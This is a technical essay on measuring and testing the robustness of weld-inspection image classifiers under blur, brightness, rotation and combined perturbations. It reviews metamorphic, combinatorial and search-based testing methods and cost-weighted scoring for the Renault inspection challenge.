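A test that uses a finite list of angles can always miss a failure between two of them. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) increased the number of combined rotations and shifts tested per image from 775 to 7,500, and accuracy fell only slightly. Small rotations and shifts may affect the detection of hairline cracks more than the recognition of the objects in that test, so a factory would have to repeat the comparison on its own parts.

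Average and worst-severity accuracy can also differ widely. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a plant disease classifier that was right on 99.6% of unaltered photographs. When its developers brightened the photographs at five levels, its accuracy averaged 56.4% but ranged from 90.2% at the mildest level to 23.9% at the strongest. The average describes none of the five levels well, and it would have been much higher if the developers had stopped at the second or third. Shen and colleagues found a related problem in ImageNet-C, a standard set of altered ImageNet photographs with five levels for each perturbation. Its noise levels leave out most mild cases, and some networks ranked differently when the test covered the whole range.

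The way a factory's conditions vary determines which measure of robustness it needs. If each weld arrives at a random angle and the camera takes one picture, average accuracy predicts the long-run number of errors, provided that the test weights each angle by how often it occurs. But a dim lamp affects every weld until someone replaces it, so the factory needs to know the accuracy at that severity. Per-image robustness measures how many welds receive the same classification regardless of their angle.

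Per-image robustness treats a weld that the classifier gets wrong at one angle in a thousand the same as a weld it gets wrong at half of them. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more gradual measure called probabilistic robustness, the probability that the classifier labels a given image correctly under a random perturbation. In the invented test, with all five angles equally likely, it is 100% for weld A, 60% for B and 80% for each of the others. The mean is 80%, the same as the average accuracy. Probabilistic robustness therefore adds information beyond average accuracy only if engineers also report how it varies from weld to weld, for example as the share of welds above 99%.

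Published results often give only the mean. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, report that a network correctly classified 90.7% of clean images of bowel tissue but had a probabilistic robustness of 40.2% under motion blur. That 40.2% could result from most images failing often or from some failing every time.

### When the photograph no longer shows the defect

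In all these definitions, the correct label y is assumed to stay the same when the photograph changes. The weld's true condition does stay the same, but blur or clipping can erase a crack from the image. A cracked weld may then look just like a sound one, so neither OK nor KO would be correct for both.

For such images, testers can keep the part's true label, require the classifier to abstain, or exclude the image from the test. The choice can change a score substantially. Suppose a strong blur erases the crack in 40 of 100 photographs of cracked welds. Of the 60 cracks still visible, the classifier marks 57 as KO and 3 as OK. For the other 40 photographs, it returns UNKNOWN 30 times and OK 10 times.

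| Rule for the 40 erased cracks | Answers that count as right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the true label | 57 of 100 | 57% |
| Require abstention | 87 of 100 | 87% |
| Exclude the images | 57 of 60 | 95% |

The classifier passes 13 cracked welds whichever rule the testers choose, but they report only three of those welds if they exclude the erased cracks.

Keeping the true label makes the score reflect what happens to the factory's customers. But it also counts errors caused by information the camera failed to record, so no amount of training can bring the score to 100%. Engineers can estimate how much of the loss is unavoidable by retraining the classifier on blurred images. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2020) did this with mammograms, using a filter that removes fine detail. For soft tissue lesions, retraining greatly reduced the damage, so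 much of the original loss came from the images being unfamiliar. Hairline cracks are more like microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. Retraining helped only slightly with those, which suggests that the filter had removed the information itself.

Excluding images in which damage hides the object suits a comparison between networks. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest level of ImageNet-C because the damage often does this. In a factory, however, the classifier still receives and labels blurred photographs, so excluding them from the test hides a risk unless an earlier check removes them. Testers also have to choose the exclusions before they see the classifier's output, or they may exclude its errors.

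Abstaining suits the factory best because it sends the weld to an operator who can look at the metal, though this takes up the operator's time. The classifier cannot tell a crack erased by blur from sound metal, so it also has to abstain on equally blurred photographs of sound welds. The decision to abstain must therefore depend on whether the image is good enough to show a crack if there were one. The Renault competition requires a verdict whenever a person can still see the weld. This criterion is too loose because a fine crack can disappear long before the weld does, so the classifier has to give verdicts on some photographs that cannot support them.

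A fourth possibility is to soften the label. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) adjusts training labels to the strength of each perturbation, based partly on studies of human vision. This can teach a network to be less confident about badly damaged images, but someone still has to decide how low the confidence must be before a weld goes to the operator.

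The same difficulty limits how stable a classifier should be. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered what people saw in them. Networks with a mathematical guarantee of stability were too stable and gave the same answers as before.

The crack in the earlier examples is 50 grey levels darker than the metal around it. No classifier can correctly label photographs of the metal with and without this crack and also keep each label under every change of up to 25 levels per pixel. An image halfway between the two photographs, in which the crack is 25 levels darker than the metal, differs from each by at most 25 levels at any pixel, so the classifier would have to label it both defective and sound. For fainter cracks, even smaller changes create the same conflict.

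### A limit based on human sight

A robustness requirement has to specify which image changes the classifier must handle. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose basing this on human performance. Under their proposal, a classifier must be reliable under every change that leaves human judgement unaffected, but not under changes beyond that point.

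Hu and colleagues first needed a common scale for different perturbations. A fixed brightness setting won't do, because its effect depends on how bright the photograph already is. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered copy. Their measure of visual change is

Δ = 1 − VIF

It runs from 0, for changes that are invisible or improve the image, to 1, when no information survives.

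Hu and colleagues then showed photographs to about 2,000 people recruited online. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, and the person had to choose between "car" and "not car". For each of eight perturbations, including brightness, defocus blur and noise, there were 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers sorted the answers by Δ and looked for the point at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. They used the same method to find a second limit, based on how often people gave the same answer before and after a change.

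The accuracy limit for ImageNet photographs was 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.87 for brightness, though the paper gives 0.8 for brightness elsewhere. People evidently recognise cars in images that have lost nearly all their measured information. The brightness limit for the much coarser CIFAR-10 images was 0.78, so a limit from one set of images does not apply to another.

The two limits lead to two requirements:

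- Correctness preservation: on altered images up to the accuracy limit, the classifier must be at least as accurate as on the originals.
- Prediction preservation: on altered images up to the consistency limit, the classifier must keep its answers at least as often as it does under barely noticeable changes.

These requirements apply to whole sets of images, whereas the earlier definitions apply to a single photograph. If five welds go from being classified correctly to incorrectly, and five others do the reverse, accuracy is unchanged and the classifier passes the first requirement. This gap matters for inspection because the five new errors might all be missed defects.

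None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Altering the images lowered accuracy by at most about half a percentage point on ImageNet and by 0.8 to 8 points on CIFAR-10.

The ImageNet failures are weaker evidence than they appear. To pass, a network's loss in accuracy plus 1.645 times the standard deviation of that loss had to be zero or less. For ResNet50, a common network, the loss under noise was 0.45 points and the standard deviation was 0.61, which gives about 1.45. With that standard deviation, ResNet50 could have passed only by being a full point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, which was impossible because it was already right on 99.5% of the clean images. Larger batches of test images would have reduced the standard deviation and made the test fairer.

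The follow-up by Shen and colleagues is more informative because it compares networks with people over the whole range of damage. It used 7,718 participants, 14 perturbations and 16 object categories. No network matched human accuracy throughout, and the gap was largest for blur, but the three best networks were more accurate than people under very heavy noise. Several types of blur affected people in nearly the same way, whereas Müller and colleagues had found that the shape of a blur can change which network does best. Human tolerance of one type of blur is therefore no evidence that a classifier will tolerate another that looks similar.

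### Whose eyes should set the limit for a weld?

Almost anyone can recognise a car, but judging a weld takes training, so the original experiment would not work for welds with untrained participants. If they can only guess whether a clean photograph shows a bad weld, blur cannot lower their accuracy. The test would find no drop at any severity and set the limit at total destruction of the image. A meaningful limit has to come from trained inspectors, who would need more than a fifth of a second to judge each image.

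Pooling all defects can also hide a drop in accuracy on one type. A blur that erases every hairline crack may leave large holes visible, and if cracks are a small share of the test images, the inspectors' overall accuracy barely changes. Collecting fewer answers from the inspectors also makes a drop harder to detect, which raises the limit, so a small experiment would produce a more demanding requirement for the classifier than a large one. A factory would do better to find a separate limit for each type of defect and use enough photographs of each, which is difficult when defects are rare.

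Even a limit set by experts' eyesight can be too low, because a program can measure differences in a photograph that no person can see on a screen. In the earlier table of brightness changes, a gamma of 2.5 left the shaded metal at 7 and the crack at 0. An inspector would probably see only black, but a classifier could easily separate the two values. Under a limit based only on human sight, missing that crack would not count as an error. The results for heavy noise suggest that such cases also occur in practice.

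The comparison is also with people looking at photographs. An inspector on the line can tilt their head or shine a torch on the weld to find cracks that the camera never recorded. If the factory wants the classifier to replace some of those checks, matching a person who looks at the same picture is a lower standard than the current one. Human performance is best used as a minimum for the classifier, alongside a separate requirement that the camera record the defects.

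Rotation needs a different approach, because VIF applies only to changes in pixel values, such as blur, noise and brightness. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, an earlier paper by Hu, Salay and colleagues, distinguishes between invariant outputs, which should stay the same when the image changes, and equivariant outputs, which should change with it. When a weld turns by 5 degrees, the verdict KO should stay the same, but the marked position of the defect should turn with the weld.

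### Deliberate attacks and new parts

Much of the research on robustness concerns deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for a tiny change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. The attacker may adjust every pixel separately, and engineers cannot test every combination of small changes to two million pixels. The effects of a lamp or a vibrating conveyor usually depend on a few numbers, such as an angle or a blur length, so engineers can test, for example, 31 angles one by one.

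Robustness to attacks is a poor guide to robustness on the factory floor. Engstrom and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand pixel attacks. It classified 21.0% of photographs correctly at all 31 angles of rotation, compared with 24.7% for the standard network. In *PRBench*, which compares 229 trained networks, training against attacks usually improved robustness to random changes as well, but Zhang and colleagues drew those changes from the same small range of pixel values that the attacks used. Together, the two results suggest that training against attacks improves robustness to random pixel noise but not to rotation.

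Manufacturers worried about sabotage should test classifiers against attacks separately from disturbances such as camera vibration and loss of focus. The Confiance.ai toolkit has one component for attacks and others for such disturbances.

Generalization to new part types is also distinct from robustness. A new seam is not an altered copy of a familiar one, so there is no severity to report and no earlier answer to compare. An engineer could measure this generalization with Renault's larger dataset by training a classifier on 11 of the 12 seams and testing it on the twelfth. Testing on rotated or blurred photographs of the 11 familiar seams would not measure it.

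## Testing a classifier with altered images

Once engineers have decided which changes a classifier must tolerate, they can make altered copies of real photographs and measure how often it classifies them correctly. The simplest test is a severity sweep, which varies one change from mild to strong and keeps everything else the same. But in a factory these changes often occur together, and there are too many combinations to test them all, so engineers need a way to choose which ones to test.

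### A severity sweep

A sweep has five steps:

1. Choose photographs from the station that are not in the training set, with enough examples of each type of defect.
2. Choose the perturbations and a range of severities for each.
3. Generate an altered copy of every photograph at every severity.
4. Run the classifier on the originals and the copies, and store each answer with its scores.
5. For each severity, plot the share of right answers, or the share that match the answer to the original, separately for sound and defective parts.

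An engineer can choose the perturbations by going through the equipment component by component. CFTL's *Retour d'expérience sur le test de la robustesse d'un système industriel* (2023), a French presentation on testing an object detector, links each camera setting to the image properties it affects. Focus and shutter speed affect blur, sensor gain affects noise, and the lens opening affects both colour and blur. White balance, noise reduction and compression inside the camera also alter the image. For an inspection station, the engineer would add the lamp and the fixture, which can change brightness, shadows and the position of the inspected part.

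The range of severities should extend somewhat beyond the operational design domain. A classifier that passes at Renault's limit of 10 degrees of rotation has almost no margin if its accuracy drops sharply at 11 degrees, and a sweep that stops at 10 would not reveal this.

Here is an invented sweep of motion blur for a classifier that answers only OK or KO.

| Blur length | Cracked welds marked KO | Sound welds marked OK |
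|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 96% | 97% |
| 5 pixels | 94% | 97% |
| 10 pixels | 81% | 98% |
| 15 pixels | 42% | 99% |
| 20 pixels | 18% | 99% |

If 2.2% of the welds are defective, as in the Renault competition, overall accuracy rises from 97.0% to 97.2% over this sweep, even though the share of defects missed rises from 4% to 82%. Accuracy rises because blur hides harmless scratches as well as cracks, which reduces false alarms, and sound welds far outnumber defective ones.

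The steepest drop lies between 10 and 15 pixels, so the engineer would repeat the test at 11, 12, 13 and 14. For rotation, small, even steps over the whole range are safer, because Engstrom and colleagues found that a network can fail at scattered angles. A single number, such as the area under the curve, can summarise a sweep but does not show where the drop occurs. Small differences in results between severities may be due to chance, especially when the test includes few defective welds.

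### Metamorphic testing

Altered copies of labelled photographs need no new labels, because a photograph of a cracked weld still shows a cracked weld after it is rotated. A factory can also test the classifier with its many unlabelled photographs.

Software testers call the lack of a known right answer the oracle problem. *MTTM* (2023), a paper on testing content moderation software, describes metamorphic testing as a common way to deal with this problem. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) illustrates this with the sine function, for which sin(π − x) equals sin(x). A tester who does not know the sine of 0.7 can still run a program on 0.7 and on π − 0.7 and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, but matching results may still both be wrong,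 since a program that returns zero for every input would pass.

For an inspection classifier f, a metamorphic relation has the form

R(f(x), f(T(x, c))) holds for every photograph x and every severity c in the chosen range

where T(x, c) is the altered copy. If R means "is equal to", this is a test of prediction stability. Renault's three possible answers allow a more useful choice, in which R forbids only a change from KO to OK.

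Such a test can reveal a minimum number of errors without labels. Suppose a classifier that answers only OK or KO changes its answer on 30 of 1,000 unlabelled photographs after a small rotation. Exactly one of the two answers for each of those 30 photographs is wrong, so the classifier has made at least 30 errors in 2,000 answers. The test does not show which answer is wrong.

This reasoning depends on the relation being true. According to *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021), defining the relations is the main difficulty of metamorphic testing. If blur or clipping has erased a crack, a change from KO to OK reflects the lost information, and the engineer may need a better lamp instead of a better classifier. The paper also calls metamorphic testing confirmatory, because it checks relations the tester has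 already written down and does not explore how the program behaves elsewhere.

### AIMOS and the Renault welds

AIMOS is a metamorphic testing program from CEA-List, a French public research institute. One of its first industrial uses was weld inspection at Renault. *AIMOS* (Lemesle, Varasse and colleagues, 2023), presented at a workshop on computer safety, describes the program and its industrial use. The tester specifies a relation between inputs and the relation expected between their outputs, and AIMOS generates the test images and checks whether the model's outputs have the expected relation. It doesn't need access to a model's internals, so CEA (2023) lists image classifiers and models for tabular data and time series among its targets.

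CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes the Renault test, in which models judged rear-axle welds from photographs. CEA-List automatically generated images of varying quality, changing focus and exposure among other things, and used AIMOS to check how accurate each model's answers remained while the disturbances stayed within set limits. It then ranked the models by stability. One graph shows the models' results on increasingly blurry images.

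The account gives no figures for the welds, model names or limits, so it shows that AIMOS can rank weld classifiers but not how robust any of them was. CEA-List adds that Renault planned to integrate the program into its quality control. Quality control would require accuracy figures as well as a stability ranking, because a classifier can give stable answers that are wrong.

Another AIMOS test covered 45 neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that steers drones away from other aircraft. If the other aircraft approaches from the mirror-image direction, the network should recommend the mirror-image manoeuvre. CEA-List reports that 42 of the networks were more than 95% stable and the other three were 60% to 70% stable.

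*CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) breaks down AIMOS results for the same 45 networks by the original answer. On average, the mirrored case gave the matching answer 99.8% of the time when the network had recommended a right turn, but only 89.7% of the time when it had answered "clear of conflict". Weld tests need the same breakdown because KO answers are rare.

### Why single perturbations are not enough

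A classifier may tolerate two disturbances separately but fail when they occur together. The earlier crack, for example, is 50 grey levels darker than the metal around it. A gain of 0.6 reduces this difference to 30 levels, a 10-pixel motion blur across the crack reduces it to 10, and the two together reduce it to 6. A classifier that needs a difference of 8 levels would pass both sweeps but miss the crack whenever the lamp is dim and the line shakes.

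Suppose an engineer tests brightness, motion blur, Gaussian blur and rotation at ten levels each, with "no change" as one of the ten. There are 10,000 combinations, and four separate sweeps, each varying one perturbation, cover only 37 of them. The standard test in the Renault competition uses about 4,570 photographs, so testing every combination would need about 46 million classifications. At 12 per second, the slowest speed that Renault allows, this would take 44 days. A faster computer would shorten this, but adding a fifth perturbation with ten levels would multiply the work by ten.

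Testing perturbations in more than one order can further increase the work. Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, applied pairs of perturbations in both orders, combining one kind of noise with another or with rotation. Their test used 69 versions of a set of 500 everyday photographs. A factory can usually avoid this extra work by applying perturbations only in the order they physically occur.

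Dai and Berleant summarised each network's results by its mean accuracy and its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of accuracy across the versions divided by the mean. They count a low coefficient as a sign of robustness, but the coefficient can also fall when a network becomes less accurate. Training a network called ResNet50 on altered images tended to lower its coefficient, but its lowest, mean and highest accuracy all fell as well.

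Combinatorial testing is an established way to reduce the number of tests. As Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and colleagues (2026) explain in *TestifAI*, it assumes that most failures require only a few settings to coincide, so the tester can choose a small set of tests that includes every pair of levels from different perturbations at least once. For four perturbations at ten levels each, 100 tests are enough. These tests can expose a harmful pair, such as strong blur with dim light, but they don't measure the classifier's accuracy under the other 9,900 combinations.

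### Predicting where accuracy falls too low

One way to fill this gap is to test some combinations and train a second program to predict the results for the rest. In *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion*, Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2024) call an image classifier reliable under combination c if its accuracy f(c) on labelled photographs altered by c is at least a chosen threshold h. The second program receives only the severities in c and predicts "reliable" or "non-reliable".

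The combinations are made up of changes in scale, rotation, horizontal shift, vertical shift, brightness and artificial rain. Because the ranges are wide, with rotation up to 90 degrees, the classifiers are unreliable under most combinations. One classifier, trained on the small CIFAR-10 pictures, was reliable under only 27 of 600 randomly chosen combinations, which leaves few reliable examples to learn from.

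Nguyen and colleagues therefore choose the combinations with a Gaussian process. This statistical model estimates the accuracy at an untested combination from the results at similar ones, and also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. The next combination to test is the one with the highest value of

q(c) = β × σ(c) + μ(c) − h

Here μ(c) is the estimated accuracy, σ(c) is its uncertainty and β sets the weight of the uncertainty. After each test, the program updates its estimates and chooses the next test. The paper's formula gives a β of about 18 after 100 tests with six distortions, so the method strongly favours unexplored regions. For example, with h at 0.85, an estimate of 0.80 with uncertainty 0.01 scores 0.13, while an estimate of 0.60 with uncertainty 0.05 scores 0.65.

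With this rule, the 600 tests on CIFAR-10 included 130 reliable combinations. The researchers then created more artificial examples by interpolating between real reliable combinations and trained the predictor on the enlarged set.

They checked the predictions against 4,096 combinations that they had tested. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted reliable combinations that are in fact reliable with the share of all reliable combinations that the predictor finds. Across six collections of everyday images, the average F1 score ranged from 0.53 to 0.80.

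For CIFAR-10, the F1 score was 0.76, and 212 of the 4,096 combinations were reliable. If precision and recall were equal, the predictor would find about 160 of the 212 and wrongly approve about 50 unreliable ones. Wrong approvals matter most to a factory, but the F1 score does not report them separately. Predictions of this quality can suggest where to test next, but a factory should not approve a condition based on a prediction alone.

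A weld test would need two changes. First, the method would need to look for unreliable combinations instead of reliable ones, because the unreliable ones should be the rare ones inside Renault's narrower operating range. Nguyen and colleagues note that replacing μ(c) − h with h − μ(c) does this. Second, the threshold would need to apply to the share of missed defects instead of overall accuracy.

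The method finds broad regions where a classifier performs badly. It can miss a narrow one, such as a few degrees of rotation at which a reflection resembles a crack, because the Gaussian process assumes that accuracy changes smoothly. It also does not identify which photographs the classifier gets wrong.

### Estimating combinations from pairs

TestifAI predicts the accuracy itself. Arif and colleagues run every test with one or two perturbations and use the results to estimate accuracy under three or more. With three perturbations at six levels each, including "none", there are 216 combinations:

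| Number of perturbations applied | Combinations | How TestifAI obtains the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | runs the test |
| 1 | 15 | runs the test |
| 2 | 75 | runs the test |
| 3 | 125 | predicts it |

The saving grows with the number of perturbations and levels. For the 10,000 combinations in the weld example, an engineer would run 523 tests. At 12 photographs per second, this takes a little over two days instead of 44 days.

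If perturbations acted independently, a tester could predict a classifier's accuracy under a combination of them by multiplying its accuracies under each one alone. Arif and colleagues give an example in which three perturbations applied separately leave accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the predicted accuracy under all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. They propose a statistical test that compares the measured accuracies for pairs of perturbations with the predicted ones. If they agree within sampling error, the tester can use multiplication for larger combinations.

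Multiplying the accuracies also counts the classifier's ordinary errors several times. One network in the study, which detects objects on roads, scored 82.2% on unaltered images. If three perturbations had no effect, accuracy would stay at 82.2% under each, but the rule would predict 0.822³, or 56%, for the combination. Dividing each accuracy by the accuracy on unaltered images before multiplying, then multiplying the product by that accuracy once, corrects the prediction.

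Even then, independence is unlikely to hold for welds. The classifier may miss the faintest cracks first under both dim light and blur. If it misclassifies the same photographs each time, the true accuracy is higher than the product. But when each disturbance removes part of a crack's contrast, as with the dim lamp and the shaking line, the true accuracy can be much lower.

TestifAI therefore uses a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. The forest is trained on the severities in each test and whether the classifier was right on each photograph. Each tree sorts examples into groups by a series of conditions, such as whether the blur is above level 2. Its output for a new example is the share of right answers among the training examples in the same group, and the forest averages these shares over 100 trees.

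Arif and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, everyday pictures, road scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions, then checked their predictions by running all the tests. They report an overall error of less than 7%, and over 90% of the errors for individual combinations were within ten percentage points. That share includes the combinations used for training, so it is higher than it would be for new combinations alone. The error in average accuracy reached 10.9 points where all three perturbations were at level 3 or above and every result was therefore a prediction.

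A random forest cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest in its training data, because its predictions are averages of measured results. If the worst pair of disturbances leaves a classifier with 40% accuracy, the forest predicts at least 40% for every combination of three, even if the true figure is 10%. The paper is unclear about how often the forest's predictions were too high, because it defines the error as predicted minus true accuracy but then describes positive errors as underestimates.

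Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI's predictions may be wrong for effects that appear only when three or more perturbations occur together, and they found that adding some three-way tests improved the predictions. An engineer could use part of the time TestifAI saves to test the most severe combinations directly.

To save more time, TestifAI runs the photographs in batches of 100 and stops a test once successive batches give nearly the same accuracy. On four of the five tasks, this raised the share of classifications avoided from 58% to between 62% and 83%. The shortcut is risky for weld inspection, because 400 photographs with the same share of defects as the competition's contain only about nine defective welds. Overall accuracy could settle long before the share of missed defects was known. The engineer should test the defective welds separately and use all of them.

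TestifAI can show, for example, that accuracy is poor when strong blur is combined with dim light. It estimates average accuracy for each combination of conditions, so it cannot show whether the same weld fails under all of them.

### Searching for small changes that cause failures

PROBE looks for the smallest changes to individual photographs that make a program fail. In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) developed it for a robot at the Danish Technological Institute that takes old laptops apart for repair and resale. The robot uses object detectors, which locate each screw as well as naming it, so the results do not carry over directly to inspection classifiers.

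PROBE changes the colour of a soft-edged round patch near an object. Seven numbers describe the patch: two for position, one for radius, one for how gradually it fades, and three for the changes in blue, green and red. The radius can be 8 to 80 pixels, and each colour can change by up to 48 levels. The result may resemble a faint reflection or shadow. PROBE does not test blur or rotation.

The search tries to reduce three quantities at once:

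- the detector's average confidence in its correctly labelled detections;
- the overlap between the detector's boxes and the true positions of the objects;
- the size of the change, calculated as the share of the image it affects multiplied by its relative strength.

These aims conflict because a stronger patch usually does more harm. PROBE therefore searches for a range of compromises using NSGA-II, a method modelled on evolution. It starts with 40 random patches, creates new patches by mixing and slightly altering the numbers that define them, and runs the detector on each altered photograph. It discards a patch if another is at least as good on all three quantities and better on at least one. Among the remaining patches, it gives priority to those that differ most from one another. After 500 generations, it has tried 20,000 patches on one photograph and kept up to 40.

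Isaku and colleagues ran the search ten times per photograph on three detectors and compared it with the same number of random trials. The table gives the share of the resulting patches that caused a failure.

| Detector's training data | PROBE | Random search | PROBE, 25 new photographs | Random search, 25 new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 42.9% | 24.3% |
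| Screws and other objects | 23.3% | 6.4% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| Also screw fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 0.7% |

The first two columns of results come from photographs in the detectors' own training data. All three detectors failed more often under PROBE on the 25 new photographs. These are closer to what the robot would encounter, though 25 is a small sample. The patches that caused failures were also smaller under PROBE than under random search.

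The detector trained with fixtures most often failed by putting a box in the wrong place, an error that a classifier can't make because it doesn't draw boxes. The other two detectors most often gave the wrong label, which is closer to a classifier confusing a sound weld with a defective one.

PROBE also helps find weaknesses that have not yet caused an error. Isaku and colleagues examined the patches that left the detections correct. Of these, 17.8% changed the detector's confidence by more than 0.05 when it was trained only on black screws, compared with about 1% when it was trained with fixtures. A weld test could do the same, because a KO score that falls from 0.95 to 0.55 still gives the right answer but leaves little margin.

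Patches that cause one detector to fail sometimes cause another to fail too. Of the patches generated for the detector trained on screws and other objects, 29.8% also caused failures in the one trained only on black screws, but only 2.4% did so in the one trained with fixtures. A factory could keep past failures as a quick first test for each new version of its classifier. Passing this test would not show that the new version is robust, since it may have different weaknesses.

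To adapt PROBE to welds, an engineer could replace the patch with four numbers (a gain, a blur length, a blur width and an angle) and have the search reduce the KO score of a defective weld. At ten levels each, however, four numbers give only 10,000 combinations, and testing them all would take half as many tests as one PROBE run, which tries 20,000 changes per photograph. The search becomes useful when there are more numbers to vary. Seven numbers at ten levels each give ten million combinations, too many to test one by one.

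When testing finds an altered photograph that the classifier gets wrong, an engineer can inspect it, add it to the training data or improve the lighting. Failures may exist even if testing finds none, because even 20,000 trials cover only a small part of the set of possible alterations.

### From failures found to failures expected

The 26.3% in the PROBE results is a share of the patches that the search produced and kept, so it is not an estimate of how often the robot would fail on laptops. The search is designed to find harmful changes, but it also keeps some very small, harmless ones because it rewards small size. Different settings could produce a different percentage for the same detector.

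To estimate how many defects a classifier will miss in production, engineers also need to know how often each condition occurs:

M = sum of p(c) × m(c) over all conditions c

Here p(c) is the share of defective parts photographed under condition c, and m(c) is the share of those that the classifier misses. Suppose 98% of defective welds are photographed in normal conditions, where the classifier misses 2%. Another 1.9% are photographed under a dim lamp, where it misses 10%, and the remaining 0.1% under a dim lamp with strong blur, where it misses 80%. The overall miss rate is 1.96% + 0.19% + 0.08% = 2.23%. Dim light with strong blur has the highest miss rate but contributes the least to the total because so few defective welds are photographed that way.

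Sweeps and TestifAI can help estimate m(c), provided engineers run them only on defective parts. Engineers have to get p(c) from records of brightness, blur and position at the station, since none of the methods supplies it. With these records, they can randomly sample conditions as often as they occur at the station and test the classifier under them. ISO/IEC (2025) has circulated a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, which suggests that accepted practice is still developing.

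If the lamp stays dim and the line shakes for a whole shift, the classifier's miss rate during that shift is 80%. A search that finds this combination gives the factory a reason to install a brightness alarm, even if the combination has never occurred there.

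## Scoring robustness when a missed defect costs more than a false alarm

A robustness score for weld inspection has to reflect how serious errors are, as well as how many there are. A missed defect can leave the factory on a car, while a false alarm takes up a few moments of an operator's time. The 2025 Renault competition's organisers assigned a number to the seriousness of each kind of error, but the formula they published for calculating robustness from a classifier's answers on altered photographs does not use those numbers.

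### The cheapest answer for a given risk

*ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* lists a cost, without a unit, for each combination of true state and answer:

| True state of the weld | Answer KO | Answer OK | Answer UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective (KO) | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
| Sound (OK) | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

One missed defect costs as much as 150 operator checks of sound welds. KO and UNKNOWN both send the photograph to the operator, but KO costs less than UNKNOWN when the weld is defective and more when it is sound, presumably because a KO answer helps the operator find a real defect faster but wastes time if there is none.

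Let p be the probability that a weld is defective, given its photograph. The expected cost of an answer is the average of its two costs, weighted by p:

- OK: 0.4(1 − p) + 3,000p = 0.4 + 2,999.6p
- UNKNOWN: 20(1 − p) + 41p = 20 + 21p
- KO: 30(1 − p) + 26.4p = 30 − 3.6p

OK and UNKNOWN have the same expected cost when p is 19.6/2,978.6, or about 0.66%. UNKNOWN and KO have the same expected cost when p is 10/24.6, or about 41%. Expected cost is therefore lowest when the classifier answers OK below 0.66%, UNKNOWN between 0.66% and 41%, and KO above 41%.

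If blur has removed all information from a photograph, p is the share of welds that are defective. In the competition's data this is 2.2%, which gives an expected cost of 66 for OK, 29.9 for KO and 20.5 for UNKNOWN, so the photograph should go to the operator. UNKNOWN still has the lowest expected cost if the share is 1.4%, as in the foundation's larger dataset. To justify an OK at 2.2%, a photograph has to lower the odds of a defect by a factor of at least 3.4, which it cannot do if it is too blurred to show a crack, even if the metal looks clean.

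This conclusion depends on the defect rate and the cost of the operator's time. If only 0.6% of the welds were defective, as in the Bosch data, the cheapest answer for an unreadable photograph would be OK. If instead both UNKNOWN costs rose by about half, UNKNOWN would no longer be the cheapest answer at any value of p, and unreadable photographs would get a KO.

The protocol also gives each of the three seams a weight, 0.2 for one and 0.4 for each of the other two, but doesn't specify how the weight enters the cost. If it multiplies every cost, the thresholds don't change. The competition's main page, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, links a seam's importance to the cost of a missed defect. If the weight multiplies only that cost, the limit for an OK on the least critical seam rises from 0.66% to about 3.4%, and an unreadable photograph of that seam would pass.

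A finite cost also cannot express the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's rule that a defective weld must never be marked OK. The lowest-cost policy passes every weld with a 0.5% probability of being defective, including the one in 200 that is defective.

### From altered photographs to a robustness score

The organisers treat each submitted classifier as a black box. According to *How to build your AI component*, they send it photographs and use only its answers, so any kind of program can compete. For the robustness test they take a subset of the standard test photographs and apply blur, brightness changes, rotation and shifts at various severities. They calculate a performance measure at each severity and take the area under the resulting curve. With evenly spaced severities and a scale from 0 to 1, this area is close to an ordinary average. The four areas then form one number:

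robustness = 0.3 × blur + 0.3 × luminosity + 0.2 × rotation + 0.2 × shift

Robustness is one of six parts of the total score.

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Performance on unaltered photographs | 0.30 |
| Robustness | 0.25 |
| Detection of out-of-range photographs | 0.20 |
| Quality of the stated probabilities | 0.15 |
| Performance on unfamiliar types of weld | 0.05 |
| Handling of gradual drift | 0.05 |

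At first the performance measure was precision, the share of KO answers that are right:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP is the number of defective welds marked KO and FP the number of sound welds marked KO. Missed defects appear nowhere in the formula. A classifier that marks one obviously broken weld KO and passes 99 other defective ones has a precision of 100%. (The protocol does not state which class it counts as positive. If it is OK, missed defects do lower precision, but only slightly, because sound welds are so much more common.)

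On 13 June 2025 the organisers replaced precision with the F1 score, which includes the number of missed defects, FN:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

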